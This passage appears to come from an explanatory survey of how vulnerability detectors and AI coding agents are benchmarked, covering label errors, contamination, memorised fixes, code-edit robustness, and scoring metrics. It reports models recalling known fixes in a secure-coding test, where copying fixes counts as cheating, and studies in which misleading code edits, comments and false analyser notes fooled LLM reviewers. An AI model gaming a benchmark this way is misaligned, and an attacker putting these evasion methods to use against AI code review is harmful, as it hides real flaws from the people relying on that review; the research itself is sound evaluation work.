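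Exact copies explain little of the drop in F1. Even if the model got every copied function in BigVul right purely from memory, removing them would lower its F1 only to about 64%, or to about 54% together with the change in base rate. This fits Croft and colleagues' finding that LineVul's recall on BigVul hardly changed when they removed near-copies.

The main candidate explanations for the remaining fall, from about 54% to 18%, are the corrected labels and the split by date. The labels probably matter a great deal, since Zhang and Chen's corrections alone removed much of LineVul's precision on BigVul. A model can no longer score by predicting which functions a commit will change. PrimeVul also has fewer vulnerable functions to learn from and a different mix of projects, so better data cannot account for all of the rest.

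For the effect of the split there is a more direct test. Szolnoki and Antal (2026), in *JavaVulBench*, collected about 30,600 Java methods (Java's name for functions) and divided the same collection in several ways. In the "new projects" split, no project appears in both training and test data. In the date split, models train on CVEs from before 2023 and face CVEs published from July 2023 onwards. The figures are F1:

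| Fine-tuned model | Random split | New projects | Later dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.422 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.343 | 0.256 | 0.097 |
| UniXcoder | 0.446 | 0.298 | 0.171 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.341 | 0.062 | 0.335 |

A random split overstates the performance of nearly all the models, but by different amounts. DeepSeek-Coder's score barely fell on the date split, but it did very badly on new projects. CodeBERT's F1 scores of zero came from calling every function safe at the standard threshold. On new projects it still ranked functions by risk about as well as UniXcoder did. A lower threshold would have given it a respectable score, so F1 underestimates the model here.

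Szolnoki and Antal attribute the gap between random and project splits to near-copies from the same project. They cannot confirm this with their data because their filter for near-copies currently has no effect on the split. The gap may also arise because a model learns a project's naming habits, or which of its components tend to have flaws.

### Is the lower score nearer the truth?

For a fine-tuned model judging single functions from new code, 18% is almost certainly a better estimate than 68%. The remaining label errors cannot explain a score as low as 18%. If 86 to 92% of the "vulnerable" labels and all the "safe" labels are right, a perfect detector would score an F1 of 0.92 to 0.96 by the formula from the previous section.

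PrimeVul has its own sampling biases. Its OneFunc labelling rule favours flaws that can be repaired in a single function over those spread across several, and its NVDCheck rule favours flaws with detailed public descriptions. Nobody knows whether these biases make the test easier or harder than finding flaws in typical code.

PrimeVul's more serious fault, which it shares with the datasets it replaced, is that the model sees only one function. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this may be "asking an impossible question", since the answer often depends on the rest of the program. A low score on PrimeVul is thus fair evidence that these detectors did not work on isolated functions, but it does little to show that a model with access to the callers would fail too.

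The share of vulnerable functions is also still high enough to make detectors look better than they would in practice. For *From Lab to Reality*, Lu and Lagaisse (2025) took 200 recent CVEs from Linux and Chromium and kept all the functions in the affected files. Only 263 of the 13,326 functions, about 2%, were vulnerable. The detector from the base-rate table would have a precision of 0.24 on this data. The share would be even lower across all of Linux or Chromium, because the researchers picked files they knew contained a flaw.

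### Open code against a company's own code

Cleaning a dataset does not remove contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Researchers can check whether a detector's fine-tuning set overlaps with the test set, but a large language model has also trained on vast amounts of public text, which may include the vulnerable code, its fix, the CVE entry and blog posts about the vulnerability.

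One way round this is to use code that has never been public. In *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* (2025), Dozono, Engesser and colleagues compared 100 known vulnerabilities from open-source Java projects with 35 from Teamscale, a commercial product with more than 1.7 million lines of code. Experts had confirmed each Teamscale flaw, and CQSE, the company behind the product, had never published them. Two of the co-authors work for CQSE.

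Each model received the full text of every file that the real fix had changed, and had to name the methods that needed repair. A report counted as correct if it included at least one method that the programmers had changed. Every other reported vulnerability counted as a false alarm, even if it was a real flaw that nobody had recorded.

| Model | Precision, open | Precision, closed | Recall, open | Recall, closed |
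|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| o3-mini | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

Average precision fell from 56% to 34% and average recall from 67% to 45%. The drop in precision was statistically significant for every model except Gemini, and the drop in recall was significant for three of the five models.

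This is strong evidence of a gap between scores on public and private code, but the cause is much less certain. Dozono and colleagues call it strong evidence that contamination inflates scores, but all 35 private flaws come from one product, written by one team in one style, and may be harder to spot. A model may also do better on public code without having memorised any of it, because it has read thousands of open-source projects and may know their libraries and conventions better than those of a company's internal framework.

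The two datasets also contain different types of flaw. Dozono and colleagues sorted the vulnerabilities into injection and access control, because the Teamscale flaws did not fit narrower categories. In the open-source set, the access-control group consists entirely of path traversal, where an attacker uses a file name such as `../secret` to reach files outside the intended folder. The Teamscale group may include different mistakes, such as a missing permission check, which leave fewer visible traces in the code. F1 fell by 27 points on average for access control, against 16 for injection. GPT-4o did slightly better on Teamscale's injection flaws than on the open-source ones, though Teamscale had only ten.

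To test for contamination more directly, the researchers split the open-source vulnerabilities by date. All five models had lower F1 on CVEs from 2023 onwards, but the drop was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and o3-mini. The researchers call the result inconclusive, but it is even weaker than that because only one of the 19 newer CVEs dates from 2024, while the models' training data ends between October 2023 and October 2024. Most of the "unseen" vulnerabilities were therefore public before the training data ended. The two Claude models may have seen all 19, so their lower scores on these can hardly be due to the cutoff.

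### How much test code is in the training data

If a model's training data is public, researchers can search it for test items. In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) searched the training data of StarCoder, the predecessor of StarCoder2, for items from 83 programming benchmarks. Their software broke each item into overlapping pairs of neighbouring words and symbols, and flagged two items as possible duplicates if they shared at least 70% of these pairs. Annotators then checked the more than 6,600 flagged matches by hand and confirmed about 1,950.

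Across the 20 C and C++ benchmarks, the average leakage rate was 0.7%. The rate was lower for the vulnerability-detection sets, at 0.3% for Devign and 0.1% for D2A. None of the 100 items checked from VulnPatchPairs, a set derived from Devign, had leaked. If these rates are right, copied test items can hardly have affected StarCoder's scores.

The estimates of overlap between the benchmarks and StarCoder's training data are probably too low, because the software compared each test item with whole training files. A 50-line function makes up so little of a 2,000-line file that the software misses the match. StarCoder's training data also contains only code under permissive licences, which would normally exclude FFmpeg and QEMU, the two projects behind the public version of Devign. Companies that do not disclose their training data may have been less selective.

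Contamination doesn't require a model to have seen the test item itself. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes direct contamination from "derivative" contamination, in which the benchmark never leaked but its source material did. Vulnerability benchmarks are an obvious case because their builders take nearly everything from public commits and CVE entries. A model could learn from a blog post that a certain TensorFlow function divides by zero without seeing a dataset that lists the bug.

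How much a leaked item helps is also uncertain. On APPS, a set of programming exercises, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter StarCoder model solved 4.4% of leaked problems at the first attempt and 0.9% of the others. That is 4.9 times the success rate, but the model still failed on more than 95% of the problems it had supposedly seen. Part of the gap may also exist because exercises popular enough to be copied widely online are easier.

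When the training data is secret, auditors have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour, such as how confidently it continues a test item. They cannot yet do this reliably. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), such methods gave the right result in 201 of 335 trials (60%).

### Models that remember the fix

Recent models sometimes reproduce known fixes. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* (2026) reported that the company threw out 63 solutions by Claude Fable 5.2, released by Anthropic in November 2026, because the model had recalled the original fixes from training. Endor Labs sells security products, and no independent count of such cases seems to exist yet.

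The Endor Labs test measures secure programming rather than vulnerability detection. Endor Labs says an agent works on code that was once part of a security fix, without being told so. Its solution must pass ordinary tests that the program works (FuncPass) and then hidden security tests taken from the original fix (SecPass). Software flags solutions that closely resemble the original fix, and a language model checks them for cheating. Copying the fix from the project's history or the web counts as cheating, but Endor Labs treats recalling it from memory as a separate, subtler problem, since human programmers also use what they remember.

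Remembering and reasoning are hard to tell apart. When Endor Labs examined Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, two of the model's repairs were very close to the originals. The company accepted them because the wording differed and the model's written reasoning derived the solution from the surrounding code, but it acknowledged that it could not completely rule out memorisation. The count of 63 depends on many such judgements, most of them made by another language model. Still, it shows that recall can be common enough to change a score, and a vulnerability benchmark built from the same public fixes runs the same risk.

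*Sifting the Noise* (2026) offers some evidence against memorisation. It tested agents that separate code checkers' real warnings from false ones. When Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek Chat saw only the file name of a test case from the widely used OWASP Benchmark, they guessed its label correctly about half the time, no better than chance. They had evidently not memorised the labels by file name, though they might still have recognised the code. An agent also reached an F1 of 95.5% on flaws in five C and C++ projects. The flaws were fixed 10 to 12 months after the model's training cutoff, so memory of the fixes cannot explain the score, though five projects is a small sample.

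### Flaws disclosed after training

Several recent tests use only newly disclosed flaws, which is the most natural way to keep models from relying on remembered answers. Models' scores do not consistently drop on these tests.

Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, compared Linux flaws from before 2025 with flaws from 2025, using pairs of vulnerable and repaired code. Eight models averaged 44.3% accuracy on the older flaws and 44.7% on the newer ones. They also fine-tuned models on older datasets and found no consistent advantage on CVEs that those datasets contained. One reason is that two datasets can share a CVE number without sharing the code. In 84% of the apparent overlaps, the training set contained nothing the model could usefully memorise, often because the vulnerable function itself was missing.

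Zibaeirad and Vieira conclude that contamination gives no measurable advantage, but their experiment could hardly have detected one. The best model scored 52.1%, where guessing gives 50%, and the averages are below 50% mainly because refusals to answer counted as errors. If a model can't do the task on familiar code, its score has little room to fall on unfamiliar code. Most of the models were also small, and the training data of one, Qwen3-4B, may run into early 2025.

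Szolnoki and Antal found something similar with stronger models. GPT-4o's F1 was 0.488 on a sample of 200 methods and 0.528 on those whose CVEs appeared after its training cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.444 to 0.480, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 0.302 to 0.286. The samples are too small for these differences to mean much, but there is no sign that remembering code from training raised the scores by a large amount.

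Dozono and colleagues point out that a flaw disclosed in 2023 may have been in a public repository for years, so a model could have trained on the vulnerable function before anyone knew about the flaw. This is less worrying than having trained on the fix, because the function would have appeared in the training data as ordinary code. But the model may still know the project well, whereas it would not know a company's private code.

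New flaws also soon stop being useful as tests, because the next generation of models will have been trained on text about them. mufeedvh's *N-Day-Bench* (2026) therefore draws fresh cases from GitHub's security advisories every month and gives agents the repository as it stood just before the fix. But fresh cases do not guarantee accurate scores. In the discussion of mufeedvh's announcement, a reader pointed to a case in which neither of two models could find the relevant file, yet the grader marked one as having missed the flaw and rated the other "excellent".

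*ZeroDayBench* (2026) tested whether agents could find and repair 22 new critical vulnerabilities in open-source programs. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 could not yet do so on their own. The benchmark had no matched set of older flaws for comparison, so it is unclear how much the models struggled because they had no remembered answers to draw on and how much because the tasks were hard. Stronger models have since replaced all three.

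## Tests that change the code slightly

Even when the labels are correct and the code is unfamiliar, a detector can give the right verdict for the wrong reason. Testers check for this by making a small edit to a function and running the detector again. The verdict should change if the edit removes the flaw and stay the same if the flaw remains.

Take `read_name` from the first section, and assume that none of its callers checks the length. Renaming `len` to `count` makes no difference to what the function does:

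```c
void read_name(const char *packet, size_t count) {
    char name[16];
    memcpy(name, packet, count);
    register_user(name, count);
}
```

Researchers call this a meaning-preserving transformation. Adding the one-line length check to the original, before the copy, also changes little of the text, but it removes the flaw. The same line after the copy comes too late. Here is how three invented detectors, each with a simple rule, would judge the four versions:

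| | Original | Renamed | Check before copy | Check after copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Safe | Vulnerable |
| Flags every `memcpy` | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Flags `memcpy` with a variable called `len` | Vulnerable | Safe | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Flags `memcpy` unless there is a length check anywhere | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Safe | Safe |

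A benchmark with only the original version would give all three detectors a perfect score, although none of them tracks what the code does. Renaming tests expose only one of them. The first detector never changes its verdict and would pass any number of renaming tests, so testers also need edits that remove the flaw. The last detector passes both kinds of test and fails only when the check is useless.

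Label noise matters much less when a tester only counts how often meaning-preserving edits change a model's verdict, because the tester doesn't need to know whether the function is vulnerable. Missing context is still a problem. If a function could be safe or vulnerable depending on its callers, a model may be close to undecided, and a trivial edit can change its verdict. That makes the verdict arbitrary, but it doesn't prove that the model misread the code.

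### Detectors that learned the wrong details

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested six fine-tuned detectors, five of them from the upper part of the public Devign leaderboard. They wrote ten edits that don't change what the code does, such as renaming the function, reordering its parameters, inserting code that never runs and adding or removing comments. An eleventh option was to apply one of the ten, chosen at random for each function.

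Average accuracy on Devign fell 2.5 points from 65.7%. On VulDeePecker, a collection of C and C++ code samples, average F1 fell 4.3 points from 0.87. These averages combine edits with very different effects. Extra white space lowered scores on Devign by less than one point and renaming by about one, but reordering the parameters lowered them by 2.3 to 10.6 points, depending on the detector. Defining and calling an extra function lowered them by up to 18.1 points. More verdicts may have changed than these averages reflect, because a wrong answer that becomes right cancels out a right answer that becomes wrong.

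Training detectors on edited code can recover some of the lost performance. When Risse and Böhme used the same edit in training and testing, the detectors recovered about two-thirds of it. When they trained with one edit and tested with another, the detectors lost 3.2 points on Devign and 5.9 on VulDeePecker, more than they lost with no edited training data. The detectors had learned to ignore only the edit they were trained on. Training on a random mix of the other edits helped somewhat but did not fully restore accuracy. A benchmark that tests robustness with edits the developers also used in training will therefore overestimate a detector's robustness.

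For the opposite kind of test, where the verdict should flip, they built VulnPatchPairs. It contains about 13,100 functions that Devign labels vulnerable, each with its version after the fix. The average accuracies were:

| Trained on | Tested on Devign | Tested on VulnPatchPairs |
|---|---|---|
| Devign | 65.7% | 43.4% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 55.9% | 59.8% |

A detector that ignores the fix gives both versions the same verdict, so it gets one of the two right and scores exactly 50%. A score below 50% means the detector reversed more pairs than it got right. CodeBERT scored 29.4%, so it must have reversed at least 41% of the pairs. Risse and Böhme conclude that the detectors can't tell vulnerable functions from fixed ones, but CodeBERT evidently responded to the fixes, in the wrong direction. Fixes tend to add code, so perhaps it had learned that longer functions are more often vulnerable.

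Label noise can't explain these results. Risse and Böhme checked 100 of the functions labelled vulnerable and found that 68 were vulnerable and 23 were not. They could not decide on the other 9. Their later audit with Liu accepted only 47 of 100. When a label is wrong, both versions of the function are usually safe, so a perfect detector would call both safe and be marked right on one of them. It would therefore score about 84% if 68% of the labels are correct, and about 74% if 47% are.

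### Chat models in 2023

General-purpose chat models can also make mistakes when code is changed slightly, even though they had not been trained on these datasets. Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, tested eight of them, including GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2, on 228 pieces of code: 48 written by hand, 30 from real projects and 150 edited versions of the handwritten ones. Changing names or adding library functions led to wrong answers in 26% of cases for PaLM2 and 17% for GPT-4.

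GPT-4's detailed results are more mixed. The researchers tried seven trivial edits, such as adding spaces or random names, on 12 pieces of code each. GPT-4 lost no correct answers across the 84 cases with its best prompt, which included worked examples, but it lost 12 with a prompt that told it to act as a security expert and work in steps. The harder edits were meant to mislead, for instance by giving a safe function an alarming name or calling a protective function in a way that protects nothing. Even with its best prompt, GPT-4 lost 10 correct answers out of 66 on these edits, half of them when the edit added a useless protective call.

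The models' explanations were often worse than their verdicts. In one test, Ullah and colleagues added a library function that is often considered unsafe, but used it safely. When asked a plain question, GPT-4's verdict went from right to wrong in 2 of 12 cases, and its explanation did so in 7. A benchmark that scores only yes-or-no verdicts would have missed most of these errors. The models also often flagged code that had already been fixed.

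Each of these edits was tried on only 9 or 12 pieces of code, and GPT-4 sometimes gave different answers to the same question, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Some of the changed answers may therefore be due to chance. These models are also three years old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

### Newer models, similar mistakes

In *SoK*, a survey with new experiments, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the same six misleading edits to C and C++ functions from BigVul. They tested GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-235B and UniXcoder, a much smaller model they had fine-tuned on BigVul. Misleading function names and useless protection fooled all seven models, usually pushing the verdict in the direction the edit suggested.

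On unedited code, UniXcoder had an F1 of about 0.85, compared with 0.61 to 0.66 for the six large models. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that specialised models can be better at the task. But UniXcoder was trained on BigVul, and the audits found that around half or more of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels are wrong. Much of UniXcoder's lead may therefore come from learning how BigVul labels functions.

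The edits changed accuracy by an average of about 4% of its starting value for GPT-4o, 6% for UniXcoder, and about 19% for Gemini and Llama. According to Wu and colleagues, robustness is largely unrelated to accuracy on unedited code. Seven models are too few to establish that, particularly when six have nearly the same F1. The results do show that models with similar scores on unedited code can differ a great deal in how much edits affect their accuracy, and a benchmark without edited code can't measure that difference.

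Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, returned to fine-tuning with five newer models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. They took vulnerable functions from PrimeVul, DiverseVul and CVEfixes and built two datasets. In one, each vulnerable function is paired with its fixed version, and in the other with an unrelated safe function. They describe a "Semantic Trap" with three symptoms:

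- The model scores well against unrelated safe functions but raises many false alarms on fixed ones.
- Its accuracy on a pair depends on how much text the fix changed.
- Meaning-preserving edits lower its score.

Models trained only on labels showed all three symptoms, but the evidence for the second is thin. The correlation between accuracy and the size of the textual change was below 0.1 for every model. That is statistically significant in a large sample but explains less than 1% of the variation.

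Training on written explanations as well as labels reduced the symptoms, but the models then missed more vulnerabilities. They still misread the order in which code runs and invented behaviour for library functions. Huang and colleagues caution that the second symptom may have disappeared partly because these models' scores were already low, leaving little room for a pattern to show.

### Changing the notes instead of the code

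Testers can also leave the code unchanged and vary the information given with it. Many security products give a language model the output of a static analyser, a program that checks code without running it. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) used 916 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions from PrimeVul and varied only the analyser's notes. Some notes were true. Others were false claims that a missing check was present, or that a check added by the fix was missing. The model was also given the function, so it could have checked every claim.

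True notes raised accuracy by only about two points, which could be due to chance. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false reassurance lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by 11 points for one DeepSeek model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven models tested later. False warnings about a missing check never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the model searched for the check and found it.

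A false alarm can't push a model much further if it already flags nearly everything, so Liu and Gao also measured how far each false note moved verdicts towards its claim. In the seven later models, the average shift was 16 percentage points larger for reassurance than for alarms. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. In another test, a model checked each note in a separate step and was then shown which notes had failed. This raised accuracy under false reassurance by 12 points for one model, but by a smaller and statistically insignificant amount for another.

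A benchmark that supplies only correct analyser output can't show how a model would handle a tool that wrongly labels code as safe.

### Are the edits a fair test?

Some of the edits in these studies are ones no programmer would make. Risse and Böhme, for example, pasted code from the training set into functions as comments. To check whether their edits looked natural, they measured how predictable each word or symbol was from the one before it, and found that all but one edit left the code about as predictable as before, or more so. This is a crude measure, since a comment full of ordinary code is bound to look predictable. Unnatural edits can still show that a detector relies on irrelevant details, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would go wrong in normal use.

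It is also hard to be sure that an edit leaves the flaw intact. Real vulnerabilities often depend on several functions and on how the program is built, so an automatic edit may change them by accident. For this reason, *Beyond True or False* (2026) applied its 26 types of edit to artificial programs from Juliet. Two of the researchers first marked the lines that cause each flaw so that the edits would not touch them. This makes the test more reliable, but the code is less realistic than real software.

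Random variation can also look like brittleness. Suppose an agent solves a task half the time, regardless of the variable names. If testers run it once on the original code and once on an edited version, it has a 25% chance of succeeding on the original and failing on the edited version, even though the edit made no difference.

In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran agents 20 times on each original task and once on each of 20 edited versions. The 54 tasks required repairing ordinary software bugs, not detecting vulnerabilities. The researchers tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, with two scaffolds on two benchmarks. Random meaning-preserving edits lowered the success rate by at most 6.7 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in only 6 of the 16 combinations. The same model could be among the least affected in one scaffold and among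 the most affected in another. At first the researchers planted too many decoys, and agents often noticed the tampering and restored the original code.

### Random edits and deliberate attacks

Mahmud and colleagues point out that their results are a lower limit on the damage that edits could do, because they chose the edits without looking at how the agents responded. An adaptive adversary would use those responses to keep trying new edits.

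Suppose each random edit has a 5% chance of hiding a certain flaw from a detector. Random edits then lower the detector's recall by only 5 points on average. But someone who can submit 50 versions, each with an independent 5% chance, has a 92% chance of getting at least one past it. The detector is robust on average but offers little protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

There is some evidence for this gap. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) found that random edits often fail to fool a detector, so it tested optimised ones. Liu and Gao report that Alexopoulos and colleagues hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from automated reviews of proposed code changes by repeatedly refining the misleading descriptions attached to the changes. Cruder descriptions sometimes backfired by arousing suspicion. However, Liu and Gao also cite a study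 by Thornton in which misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models in a test with 100 samples.

Which figure matters depends on who writes the code. A company scanning its own programmers' work mostly needs to know how well the detector handles ordinary variation, and a worst-case test would underestimate its usefulness. If the detector also has to stop malicious contributors, it will be far less safe than a test with random edits suggests.

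### Frontier agents and ordinary rewrites

Most of the detectors described so far are old, small or limited to a single function. The best evidence on recent agents comes from Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*. They noticed that agents working on CyberGym tasks could find a flaw in one version of a program and miss it in the version before or after. In the networking library Mongoose, a programmer had moved a few lines into a separate helper function. An agent found the flaw in the version before this change, but in the version after it, the agent followed false leads and ran out of budget.

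The researchers then collected 2,047 C and C++ commits and identified 48 common kinds of rewrite in them, such as moving repeated code into a shared function. They applied the 21 most frequent kinds to CyberGym programs. After each rewrite, they ran the program's own tests and confirmed that a known PoC still triggered the flaw. These checks give far stronger assurance than earlier studies had. The agents received the code without any description of the flaw and had to produce a PoC that passed the differential check.

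GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, succeeded in 63.3% of attempts on the original programs and 36.8% on the rewritten ones. Across six combinations of model and scaffold, including ones with GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the average fell from 32.8% to 20.4%. These realistic rewrites lowered success more than six artificial edits from earlier research, on which GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 49.7%. Among the artificial edits, reformatting the code did not lower success, but confusing variable names cut it to 23.3%.

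Even with four times the usual budget, GPT-5.6 Sol still did about 20 points worse on the rewritten programs. In a further test, Zhu and colleagues told the model which kind of edit they had used and let it rewrite the code again before searching for the flaw. It regained 25.9 points on the artificially edited programs but only 3.5 on the naturally rewritten ones.

These results show that recent agents can be brittle, but they probably exaggerate how much. To save money, the researchers used only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved in their original form at a higher reasoning setting. Some of those programs may have happened to be written in a way that made the flaw easy to find. Almost any kind of rewrite would then make these tasks harder on average, even if rewrites helped as often as they hurt across all of CyberGym.

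One of the study's checks fits this explanation. On four tasks, the researchers reversed the rewrites, for example by moving code out of shared functions instead of into them. Success fell from 50% to between 0 and 33%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the edit matters more than its direction, but success would also be expected to fall if the originals were unusually easy versions. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because agents that played no part in choosing the tasks also did worse on average. A few rewrites helped some of these agents, and one raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 16.7% to 26.7%. The sample is also small, with only about 20 tasks and three attempts at each, judging by the published percentages.

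If slight changes to the code help a model on some tasks and hurt it on others, its result on any one task is partly luck, but its average score over many tasks may still be about right. The average is too high only if the benchmark's versions are easier for the model than other versions of the same code, perhaps because it memorized them or because testers kept the tasks it could solve.

To find out whether the strongest models of 2026 are still brittle, researchers would have to choose tasks without regard to whether a model had solved them. They would then make perhaps ten equivalent versions of each vulnerable program, confirm with a PoC that the flaw survives, and run the agent several times on each version. If the success rate varied more between versions than between repeated runs on the same version, the model would be brittle. If the model also consistently succeeded more often on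 the original program, the ordinary benchmark score would be too high.

The test should also include repaired copies of every version, so that an agent can't pass by reporting a flaw everywhere. Measuring resistance to attack would require a separate trial in which an adversary sees the agent's answers and adapts. Zhu and colleagues left out Claude Mythos, one of the highest-ranking models on CyberGym, because few people had access to it, so their results do not cover the top of the range.

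## How scoring rules change the result

A model's answers can get very different scores under different scoring rules. Suppose a model reads `read_name` from the first section and replies: "Vulnerable. `memcpy` copies `len` bytes without checking that they fit. CWE-119." An engineer could repair the code from this reply alone. A test that compares only the label counts it as right. A test that requires the exact category counts it as wrong, because the category in the answer key is CWE-787, out-of-bounds write, and CWE-119 is the broader category above it. A test that requires the line changed by the fix also counts it as wrong, because the programmer put the check on the line before the `memcpy`.

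Researchers can isolate the effect of a scoring rule by rescoring a model's saved answers under a different rule. Other choices, such as the limit on answer length, change the answers. Researchers have to run the model again to test those choices, so random variation between runs also affects the results.

### One set of answers, two rankings

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, ran paired tests on 68 models. They tested seven models, accessed through their providers' online services, on six sets of pairs: PrimeVul, VulnPatchPairs, PairVul, JitVul, SecLLMHolmes and a new set they pooled from several sources. They tested the other 61, which were open models with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters, on only 1,000 pairs from the new set. Each model judged every function three times, and the researchers used the majority verdict.

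Cichoń and Dmitruk varied three choices that differ between published evaluations: the metric, the way of reading a verdict from the answer, and the output budget, which limits the answer's length. They reused saved answers to test the first two but had to generate new ones to test the budget.

The metric mattered most. These are the results of the seven models on the new set, where the net score is the pair-correct rate minus the rate of reversed pairs:

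| Model | Flag rate | F1 | Pair-correct | Reversed | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 0.672 | 0.111 | 0.019 | 0.092 |
| Grok 4.3 | 68% | 0.667 | 0.254 | 0.037 | 0.217 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 0.661 | 0.173 | 0.047 | 0.126 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 0.628 | 0.177 | 0.019 | 0.158 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74% | 0.608 | 0.082 | 0.056 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 0.590 | 0.207 | 0.112 | 0.095 |
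| Qwen3-Coder | 48% | 0.524 | 0.102 | 0.034 | 0.068 |

GPT-5.2 ranks first by F1 but fifth by pair-correct rate, while Claude Opus 4.8 moves from fourth to third. GPT-5.2 caught 93% of the vulnerable functions but also flagged 84% of the repaired ones.

The pattern holds across all 42 combinations of the seven models and six sets. Cichoń and Dmitruk measured it with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the results in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation between F1 and the share of pairs in which the model flagged both functions was 0.86. The correlation between F1 and the pair-correct rate was only 0.16, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

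### The score of a detector that ignores the code

A detector that flags each function with probability *p*, whatever the code contains, illustrates why F1 behaves like this. Cichoń and Dmitruk use it as their null model, the baseline a real detector has to beat.

As explained in the first section, such a detector gets a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*). It reverses a pair with the same probability, because a reversal consists of the same two verdicts swapped, so its net score is zero for every value of *p*.

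Half the functions in a paired test are vulnerable, so a null model that flags functions at random with probability *p* has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of *p*. Its F1 is therefore 2*p* ÷ (1 + 2*p*), which rises with *p* and reaches 0.67 when the model flags every function. GPT-5.2's F1 of 0.672 is almost the same as the score for flagging everything.

The same algebra applies to real models. A model with flag rate *p* and net score *s* has an F1 on pairs of (2*p* + *s*) ÷ (1 + 2*p*). Each F1 in the table is therefore the sum of a part due to the flag rate alone and a part due to flagging vulnerable code more often than fixed code. The two parts are 0.64 and 0.03 for GPT-5.2, and 0.56 and 0.07 for Opus. Opus's second part is more than twice as large, but GPT-5.2 has the higher F1 because it flags code more often.

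F1 measures a model's flag rate more than its ability to detect vulnerabilities. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that this is true of function-level scores in general, but it is not true of accuracy on balanced pairs, which equals exactly 0.5 + *s*/2. By accuracy, Opus would beat GPT-5.2, 57.9% to 54.6%.

The net score also equals an older statistic called Youden's J, the share of vulnerable functions that a model flags minus the share of safe functions that it flags. *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark for security scanners, objects that J gives missed vulnerabilities and false alarms the same weight, even though a missed vulnerability can lead to a breach and a false alarm takes up an analyst's time. This is a good reason not to choose a product by net score alone, but it matters less when testing whether a model can tell vulnerable code from repaired code at all.

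### Scoring below a coin toss

Of the 68 models, 37 had net scores statistically indistinguishable from zero, 30 were clearly above zero, and one was clearly below. The best score was 0.22. The 37 included models that flagged almost nothing and models that flagged everything.

Tossing a coin for each verdict would get 25% of pairs right on average, a higher score than 65 of the 68 models achieved. The coin would give the two versions of a function different verdicts half the time, and half of those pairs would be correct and half reversed. Most models usually give both versions the same verdict, so they get fewer pairs right but also reverse fewer. Their lower scores therefore don't show that they are worse than a coin at detecting vulnerabilities.

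Of the 68 models, 64 gave both versions in a pair the same verdict more often than chance would produce at their flag rates. Cichoń and Dmitruk say that the text shared by the two versions determines the verdicts. "Mostly determines" would be more accurate, since Grok 4.3 gave different verdicts in 29% of pairs and was usually right about which version was vulnerable.

The pair-correct rate can therefore also mislead. Qwen3-8B, a small model, had a higher pair-correct rate than Opus on four of the six sets, but it reversed 6 to 12% of pairs, compared with 0 to 4% for Opus. Its net score was higher on only two sets. Even by net score, a modified 27-billion-parameter Qwen model matched Grok 4.3 on the new set, so these tests separate large and small models poorly.

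### Where to set the alarm

The F1 of a fine-tuned classifier also depends on where testers set its threshold for flagging a function. In the invented test from the first section, a model flagged 50 of 1,000 functions, 15 of them correctly, for an F1 of 0.43. If the same model flagged 20 functions at a higher threshold, 12 of them correctly, its precision and recall would both be 0.60. Its F1 would also be 0.60, a 40% increase without any change to the model.

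In *VulnBench*, Norton, Eyers and Liesaputra (2026) found that choosing the threshold for calling code vulnerable well raised F1 by as much as 54%. They tested older classifiers, such as CodeBERT and CodeT5, on eight datasets, mostly of C and C++ code. If one team tunes the threshold and another keeps the default, readers may learn little about the models by comparing their scores. In an extreme case, Szolnoki and Antal's CodeBERT scored zero because it called everything safe at the default threshold.

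A useful classifier can score poorly at its default threshold, but tuning the threshold can also hide the fact that a classifier is useless. If a classifier cannot recognise fixes at all, the threshold that gives it the highest F1 on balanced pairs is one that flags everything, which scores 0.67. If testers tune the threshold on the test data, the score will also overestimate how well the classifier performs on new code.

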